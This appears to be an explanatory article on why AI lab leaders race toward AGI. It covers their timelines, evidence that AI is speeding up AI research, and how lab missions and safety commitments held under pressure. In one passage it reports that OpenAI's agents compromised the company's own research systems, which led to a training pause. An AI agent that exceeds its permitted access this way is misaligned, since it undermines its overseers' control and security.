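# Belief in AGI and "better us than them" reasoning among AI lab leaders

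## The companies, the people and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A handful of companies are trying to build it, and most of their leaders want to build it quickly. Part of the reason, as in other industries, is that a great deal of money is at stake and governments want their own country's firms to stay ahead. But the leaders also say that AGI is near, that building it is their company's purpose, and that it will transform human life. Many add that someone will build AGI anyway, so a more careful or better-intentioned developer should be in the lead. People have used this "better us than them" argument to justify founding new companies as well as speeding up existing ones.

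The leaders' sincerity matters for policy. A treaty between the United States and China might remove one reason to race, and a collapse in AI share prices might weaken another, but neither would do much to sway someone who believes that each year of delay causes deaths. Much of the talk of winning also rests on the assumption that a country with a large enough lead in AI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. If it could not, reaching AGI first would be worth much less, at least to a government.

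### Six companies

A frontier developer, or "lab" for short, is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Altman has been chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023 when the board removed and then reinstated him.

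Former OpenAI employees founded three of the other labs. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's head of research, left with his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and its models are called Claude. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross left a year later, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

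Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in March 2023. Its stated goal was a "truth seeking" AI with a "rebellious streak" (Fortune, 2026). xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI, which the company now uses (Reuters, 2026, *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*). Musk is chief executive of the parent company, and Michael Nicolls, who came from SpaceX's satellite business, has been president of the AI unit since April. All 11 researchers who founded xAI with Musk have left.

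Google DeepMind has older roots than any of these. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 (Gizmodo). In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research teams, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab (Fortune, 2023). He led it until 5 August 2026, when he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, now runs it. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president under Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet, and does not have the title of chief executive.

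Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was a social media company before it began working on AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded Facebook in 2004 and is still chief executive, opened an AI research lab there in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In 2025 Zuckerberg created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of a data-labelling company, to lead it.

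### What people mean by AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ over how much human work the AI must cover and which humans it must match. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and every field. Under the definition in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the AI needs to cover only most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ more between rival companies than between these two papers, which share two authors.

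OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Amodei prefers the phrase "powerful AI", and describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. OpenAI's definition compares AI with workers across the economy, while Amodei's compares it with the best human minds. A system that did most paid jobs slightly better than the people who now hold them would meet OpenAI's definition, even if it never produced an idea worth a Nobel Prize. A system that outclassed every living biologist and mathematician might not meet it, because it might be hopeless at jobs like running a hotel, which are more typical of the world's paid work.

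This makes the leaders' forecasts harder to compare than they seem. In the statements Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collected, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman were each forecasting something slightly different, though they sound as if they agree. Amodei wrote that AI of the Nobel-winning kind could arrive "as early as 2026". Hassabis thought "human-level AI" was probably three to five years away. Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", a phrase that leaves the definition open.

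Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Many who expect AGI expect superintelligence to follow soon after through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its more capable successors, which then help build theirs. People disagree about how fast this process could go.

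The word also has a recent political use. Reuters reported that Musk's October renaming followed a push by President Donald Trump to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump uses the term for any AI, regardless of its capability. "SI" in a company's name is therefore not evidence that the company has built, or is close to building, superintelligence in the technical sense.

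### Money, state rivalry and conviction

The reasons for building AGI fast fall into three groups. One is financial and includes revenue, investment, share prices and the need to keep expensive researchers from leaving for a competitor.

State rivalry is the wish for one's own country to reach AGI before another does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who give the most careful account of it, call it "AGI Racing". They say an actor races when it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI faster than others. Its priorities are then to avoid rules that would slow its own side and to try to slow the other side. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for "complete world domination". The actor is usually the US government, and in 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project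 to acquire AGI. But company leaders use the argument too. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

The remaining group, conviction, covers beliefs about how near AGI is, a company's mission, the transformation of human life and the value of having a careful developer at the front. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss one such reason separately from competition between states, and it would apply even if there were only one country. If AGI that does what its makers intend could cure diseases, counteract ageing and speed up economic growth, then, other things being equal, it is better to have it sooner.

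In practice, people mix these reasons. OpenAI has argued against restrictions on the use of copyrighted material, saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Avoiding those restrictions would also save OpenAI a great deal of money.

One way to separate a leader's reasons for hurrying is to imagine that AGI promised no profit and that no foreign government wanted it. A leader who would still hurry is acting from conviction. Nobody can run this experiment, so the best substitute is to look for times when profit and foreign competition gave leaders little reason to hurry, or gave them reason not to.

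Hassabis is one such case. In August 2026 he told his staff that he had been working towards AGI "my whole life" (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). The founding of DeepMind in 2010 supports this, because at that time there was no market for AGI, no government was racing to build it, and anyone mainly after money had easier ways to make it. The removal test therefore suggests fairly clearly that he would have wanted to build AGI even without the money or the rivalry. Whether he would have wanted to build it *fast* is less certain, because someone can pursue a lifelong goal slowly.

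The test can't separate the two motives in Pichai's message to the same staff on the same day. He wrote of earnings, of more than 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app, and of the need to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier". He also wrote that shaping the future of AGI was "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity". Perhaps Pichai would want to accelerate for humanity's sake alone. But he runs a company with shareholders, and everything he proposed also served the company, so he would have made the same decisions under either motive.

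The test has another limit when applied to the "better us than them" argument, because it removes money and foreign governments but not the other labs. By this standard, someone who hurries only because a less careful company might build AGI first is acting from conviction. They would lose that reason if the other companies stopped, whereas a person motivated by the diseases AGI might cure would not. The two motives can sound alike in a speech, but they would lead to opposite behaviour if all the labs could agree to slow down.

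### The evidence and its weaknesses

Public essays and interviews make up most of the record. They set out the leaders' reasoning at length, and critics can later hold the leaders to what they said. But they are less reliable as evidence of what the leaders believe, because their audience includes regulators, investors and the researchers every lab is trying to recruit. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may well believe this, but such a policy would also be very good for Meta. Even a sincere belief can come from motivated reasoning, the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants.

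Private emails are closer to what people say when they don't expect the public to read them. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, made a number of them public, including messages from 2015 about why to start the company. But lawyers on each side choose the emails that help their client. In many of the messages, one founder is also trying to persuade another, so they are good evidence of which arguments worked on insiders but somewhat weaker evidence of what the writer believed. The writers may also think differently now than they did when OpenAI had no product or revenue.

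Company documents include charters, mission statements, staff memos and securities filings. Filings are the most dependable on questions of money, because US law penalises false statements to investors. They reveal almost nothing about private motives, which investors have little reason to ask about. SpaceX has described its work in two very different ways, each to suit its readers, though both descriptions may be honest. When it announced the merger with xAI, Musk described the mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe", as quoted by Fortune. Four months later, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, SpaceX filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the securities regulator. That filing, which names Musk on the cover as chief executive, describes a potential market of $28.5 trillion, 93% of it in AI.

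A person who gives up money or power for a belief probably holds it, so such decisions are better evidence than words, but it can be hard to establish what the person gave up. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (a company whose legal purpose includes a public good alongside profit) that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Nolan, Dean said that working outside a public company left room for choices that were not purely in its financial interest. His move may reflect conviction, but Alphabet is a founding investor, and a founder's stake in an AI company can become worth far more than the salary it replaced.

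Hassabis said he was changing roles to concentrate on the big picture at a pivotal moment, and giving up control of a leading lab is a real sacrifice. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that, at the time, Google's next flagship model was months late, several top researchers had gone to competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead. An outsider cannot tell how much of the decision came from Hassabis putting AGI's consequences before his job, and how much from Google replacing the manager of a late product.

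### Two terms from nuclear strategy

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike. States protect it by making at least some of their weapons very hard to find or destroy. The United States spreads its weapons among missile silos, submarines and bombers, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also move missiles by road on trucks. When two rivals both have this capability, each can devastate the other even after suffering the first blow. This condition is called mutual vulnerability, or, in an older term, mutual assured destruction. Striking first would then be suicidal, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces a podcast on global risks. In the same interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace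 said that the American economy is about 15 times larger than Russia's, yet the United States still cannot force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough. A lead in AI would change this only if it allowed a state to destroy its rival's weapons, disable the networks that command them, or block the missiles in flight. The claim that it would is the disarming premise, and analysts of AI and deterrence disagree about whether it is true.

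## The belief that AGI is near

When lab leaders explain why they are in a hurry, most begin by saying that AGI is near. They usually make three other claims as well: that AGI is possible, that someone will build it whatever anyone does to prevent it, and that whoever leads will shape the outcome. AGI can't be near unless it is possible, but the claims are otherwise largely independent, so evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

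Human cloning looked possible and near after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1996, but it was not inevitable. Dozens of countries banned it, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed case. The atomic bomb did arrive, but the United States, which built it first, had less control over what followed than it might have hoped. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

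### Which leader believes what

Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg all think AGI is possible and have said it is probably close, though they differ on how close. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, though it "could also be considerably further out". He saw a "very strong chance" of it within the next few years. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest.

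Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "the takeoff has started", meaning that AI had begun the rapid climb towards superintelligence. A month later, Zuckerberg wrote in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight". Neither gave a year for AGI. The closest Altman's company, OpenAI, has come to a date is its target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, set in *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

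Hassabis is the most cautious of the five. In January 2026 he put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. His lab had expressed a similar view in a safety paper the year before. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the competing lab Anthropic, noted in *Import AI 407* (Clark, 2025) that this "typically quite understated organization" now treated AGI by 2030 as a possibility.

Amodei is again the most explicit about inevitability, writing that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". Musk said in 2025 that AI was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Hassabis seems to hold a weaker view. He has argued for an international AGI research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which implies that he thinks governments and companies still have some choice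 about how AGI arrives.

The claim that the leader shapes the outcome is applied to both countries and companies. Altman and Amodei want democracies to lead, while Zuckerberg wrote about companies in his letter. He contrasted Meta's plan to give everyone their own superintelligence with the plans of others in the industry, who, he said, wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. This difference matters only if the company that builds superintelligence gets to decide how it is used.

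These last two claims are in tension. Amodei thinks AI is inevitable because the formula for building it is "incredibly simple", so that if one company did not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". But if others are nearly as fast, the leader is only slightly ahead and has little time to shape anything. Both claims can hold only if a short lead can grow, and recursive self-improvement is the usual reason for thinking it can. A lab whose AI did most of its research might widen a lead of a few months. How much AI speeds up AI research therefore affects the value of leading as well as when AGI arrives.

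### Computing power and benchmarks

Amodei expects AGI soon mainly because of scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. These laws describe how AI models improve by predictable amounts as developers train them with more computing power. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), which Amodei co-wrote, found that a language model's error in predicting text is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so cutting the error by 10% takes about eight times as much computing power.

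This progress is steady only while computing power keeps multiplying, so a shortage of money, chips or electricity would slow it. The formula describes how well a model predicts text. Researchers have observed that better prediction comes with useful abilities, but nobody has derived from the formula the point at which a model could run a laboratory. Amodei says that AI gets predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure", which leaves open how well it does at skills that are hard to measure, such as judging which research question is worth a year's work.

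METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the programming tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the figure was four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling roughly every five months. If the trend continued, by the second half of 2027 AI would be completing tasks that take a person a full working month.

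This is probably the best simple argument that AGI is near. Its obvious weakness is that the tasks are in software and have clear right answers. It is also unclear whether the pace is still increasing. Epoch AI tested four measures in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. On three of them, models that reason step by step before answering improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds, while the fourth showed no acceleration.

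### How much AI speeds up AI research

Since 2025, the leaders have relied increasingly on a newer argument, that AI now does part of the work of building AI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that this was already "substantially accelerating" Anthropic's progress, and that in one to two years AI might build its successor on its own. Outsiders had little besides the labs' own statements to judge such claims by until three sets of measurements came out in the autumn.

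The most thorough is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

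METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

These numbers are softer than they look. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and when METR included models from all developers the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. There is some reason to. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the outside forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had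 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement.)

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

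OpenAI instead measured the share of research tasks that its agents finish. In November it published a follow-up to its September post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

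A doubling in seven months does not mean that research goes twice as fast. If agents did half of the work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so research would speed up by a factor of two at most. OpenAI likewise warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate would become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what its agents produced, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

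Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, listed "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as a main finding, although AI was automating some parts of the process. In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) added that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks and that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying that the self-improvement process ran by itself.

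The two statements can both be true. AI could take over much of the debugging and testing and speed up model releases, while underlying capability kept growing at its old rate. But they leave opposite impressions, and the October report is the better evidence because Google was assessing a risk and had looked specifically for an overall speed-up. In November, a new chief was describing the momentum of a lab that many people thought had fallen behind.

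Together, the measurements are strong evidence that AI is speeding up at least one leading lab, but they do not establish that AI can take over the research. Owen (2026) tested that question for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and his early answer was no.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The leaders have been making predictions for long enough that some have come due.

In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human over an hour's conversation. That was a good forecast, though many people thought it wild at the time.

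In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. This was too early. Ten months later he said AI was writing "much of the code" at Anthropic, which uses AI for programming far more than most companies. But he was right about the direction, and AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading labs.

Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years. No such system existed two years later. In March 2026, shortly before the longer deadline, OpenAI's agents could finish fewer than a quarter of research tasks that take a person an afternoon. By then Musk had moved the date to 2026 or 2027 in a forecast at Davos, which was about as far ahead as his earlier forecast had been.

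OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2025 that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By "intern" it means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says it succeeded, and this counts as meeting the target, though OpenAI chose the definition and measured the result itself.

At least one forecast underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026.

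Five forecasts are too few to measure accuracy, but the leaders seem to do better when predicting particular abilities a year or two ahead than when predicting AI that surpasses people at everything, as forecasts of AGI do. Many of their statements about AGI are also hard to prove wrong. Amodei's "as early as 2026", for instance, would be consistent with powerful AI arriving in 2035.

### The case for longer timelines

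Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who has long argued for later dates, gave his estimates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil has argued since at least 2025 that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need computing power. A million AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. OpenAI's data give this argument some support. The company calls compute a "gating factor" and says that its own supply grew significantly over the period in which its researchers ran more experiments. Others doubt that new ideas would change the economy quickly even if AI had them. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant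 idea must still go through procurement and production. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. That survey is now three years old, and estimated timelines have shortened a great deal since.

Patel's view used to be closer to Erdil's. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

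How much weight that deserves depends on how similar AI research is to mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can practise on mathematics and learn at once whether it succeeded. Some AI research also gives quick feedback, since a change to a training method either lowers the error or doesn't. Feedback is slower when researchers are choosing what to try on a very expensive training run. Patel's change of mind is still notable because he runs no lab and had publicly taken the other view. Erdil disagrees with him, but still sees a one-in-five chance of superhuman AI within about two years. Either estimate is high enough that anyone planning for the next few years would have to take AGI seriously.

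### From "near" to "hurry"

Even if AGI is a few years away, it doesn't follow that a lab should speed up. Turing Post reports that in February 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told the Gemini team in a memo that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and recommended 60-hour weeks. On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, assumed equally rapid progress but concluded that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, his post appeared on the same day as OpenAI's post about how fast its research was going.

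Brin's conclusion also depends on early arrivals gaining something that latecomers cannot. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years, a company that had built its data centres on the assumption of five would be out of position for the most valuable technology in history. He preferred to risk wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars. This is reasonable if a company that falls behind cannot catch up. But xAI became a frontier developer even though Musk founded it more than seven years after OpenAI began, so being late has not been a permanent disadvantage so far. It could become one if recursive self-improvement lets the leader pull away.

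A leader who believes AGI is near may also want to hurry because people go without its benefits for every year it is delayed. That argument would apply almost as well if AGI were thirty years away, though the benefits would feel less immediate.

The case for slowing down depends on different premises: that nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, and that extra time would help. Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) well enough to justify full speed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he wanted a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November 2026 Hassabis said that society was "not ready" for the AI future (quoted in FutureSearch, *Gemini 4 frontier and Hassabis forecasts*). For someone who holds these premises, a near date for AGI is a reason to slow down because it leaves less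 time to prepare.

Slowing down must also be possible, and the evidence from inside OpenAI is mixed. In July the company discovered that its agents had compromised its own research systems, and it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In August it added security restrictions to its new Astra model. The following week, according to OpenAI, the computing power used for one type of training on that class of model fell by 59%, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The company could clearly hold back a particular model, but slowing its research as a whole would have required a decision about what to do with the idle chips.

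Amodei doubts that AI development can be slowed much. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He also wanted democracies to restrict China's access to chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. So he accepted that AGI being near was a reason for care, but his beliefs about competitors led him to continue at speed. Since then he has called for pacing AI development.

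The forecasts also assume that the labs will keep moving fast. Amodei's forecast of a few years depends on the exponential trend continuing, which requires someone to keep paying for it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, state this condition in predicting a century of technological progress in a decade on a path "where we keep scaling AI without collectively agreeing to slow down". A lab leader who says that AGI is two years away is partly predicting what their own company and a handful of others will choose to spend. If these companies all spent less, AGI would be further off, so its nearness alone doesn't show that they have to move fast.

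## Company missions and what they have held to under pressure

Leaders often justify this spending by citing their company's mission. A mission might commit a company to building AGI itself, to building it before anyone else, or only to making sure that AGI goes well. A company with the third kind of mission could, in principle, let someone else build AGI.

### What the missions commit the labs to

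In April 2026, Altman restated OpenAI's mission in *Our principles*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's mission. Anthropic states its legal purpose in its securities filing, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The other three labs set out their missions in founding announcements or, in Meta's case, in Zuckerberg's 2025 letter.

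| Lab | Stated purpose | Must it build AGI itself? | Must it be first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity" | No, helping others to build it also counts | No, but its charter calls for being at the "cutting edge" |
| Google DeepMind | "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | It must build AI, though not necessarily AGI | No |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit | It must develop advanced AI | No |
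| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | To understand the universe | Only if understanding the universe takes AGI | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | To build a safe superintelligence, its only planned product | Yes | No |
| Meta | To bring personal superintelligence to everyone | Not strictly, since it could distribute another company's | No |

Safe Superintelligence's mission depends the most on the company building the technology itself. The company would have little left to do if another one made a safe superintelligence first. OpenAI's mission depends on this the least, since OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

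The legal purpose in Anthropic's filing includes developing advanced AI, so the company could not easily become an institute that only studies AI safety. But the same filing also describes an aim to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*), which a company could do without training a frontier model.

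Neither xAI's mission nor Meta's mentions safety. Musk has argued that an AI curious about the universe would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting, so he expects safety to follow from curiosity. Zuckerberg is mainly concerned with who gets to use superintelligence.

If no mission requires a lab to be first, the pressure to be near the front must come from somewhere else. OpenAI argued in its charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly argues that careful developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. These are empirical claims about what gives a company influence, so someone could share either company's mission and still think the best way to serve it was to work for a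 regulator.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI worried in its charter that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

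Few companies have promised anything like this. But the clause leaves nearly every hard decision to OpenAI, including whether another project shares its values and takes safety seriously. Leaders who think their own company is the careful one are unlikely to judge a competitor generously. OpenAI also estimates the chance of success, and no outsider has the power to check its estimate or make it act. OpenAI did not define assistance, which could mean handing over chips and researchers or only sharing safety research.

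The clause works best when one project is clearly ahead. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic would meet the numerical condition, but OpenAI could reasonably say that Anthropic was not about to build it first, and keep competing without breaking its word. The clause is therefore weakest in a close race, when the danger OpenAI described would be greatest.

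Acting on the promise could also cause legal trouble. Felstead's list of antitrust concerns about cooperation between labs includes agreements that restrict output or divide up a market. If one leading lab agreed to stop competing with another, a regulator might see the agreement as either type.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the company does not appear to have formally withdrawn the clause. But Altman left the clause out of the five principles he published that April, as Euronews (2026) noted, and OpenAI (2026) said in a June policy agenda that those five principles guide its work.

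Altman comes closest to the old clause when he writes that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader in one way, because it could apply even if nobody else were ahead. But it doesn't specify what would trigger it, and it wouldn't require OpenAI to stop competing. In the same post, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but he did not explain what had happened to the old clause.

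### OpenAI's change of structure

In 2018, the promise did not require OpenAI to give anything up, because it was a non-profit with no product. The following year it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the non-profit controlled, and capped what investors could earn. The earliest investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake in the company instead. The Fletcher School reported that the company was valued at more than $500 billion and that OpenAI estimated the foundation's stake at about $130 billion, roughly a quarter of the total.

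OpenAI has said since 2019 that building AGI costs far more than donors would give, a claim that is hard to dispute. It also points out that the foundation still appoints the company's board and is now one of the richest charities in the world. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, negotiated over the restructuring and said he had won concessions to ensure that the charity's assets would be used for their intended purpose. Critics, including Musk in his lawsuit, reply that people have made private fortunes from something donors funded as a charity.

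How much the charity lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the old structure, it would have received little if OpenAI had become an ordinary large company, because most of the profit would have fallen below the caps. If AGI had earned profits on an unprecedented scale, the charity would have received most of them. Now it gets about a quarter in either case, plus the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI therefore gave up much of the charity's claim on the largest gains, which the caps were meant to share.

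The wording of OpenAI's mission changed over the same period. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured. Willison (2026) showed in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI had cut a longer statement to a single sentence in 2024. The loss of "safely" is weaker evidence of a change in OpenAI's priorities than it seems. The remaining sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 charter, which also lacked the word, although the charter's next sentence mentioned "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI also deleted a phrase about not being constrained by a need to generate financial returns, which is more revealing because it matches a change in how the company operates.

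### Anthropic's amended safety policy

Anthropic made its most specific promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and committed Anthropic to stronger safeguards for any model that crossed one. Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It dropped the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026.

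Anthropic (2026) wrote that the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. It added that governments had moved slowly, and that it looked impossible for one company to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, described the highest level of security against state hackers as "currently not possible".

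Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have had to pause.

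Many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now considered all labs' safety commitments worthless. In Anthropic's defence, the promise was never unconditional. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund also think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment to pause was binding, and failed to correct it.

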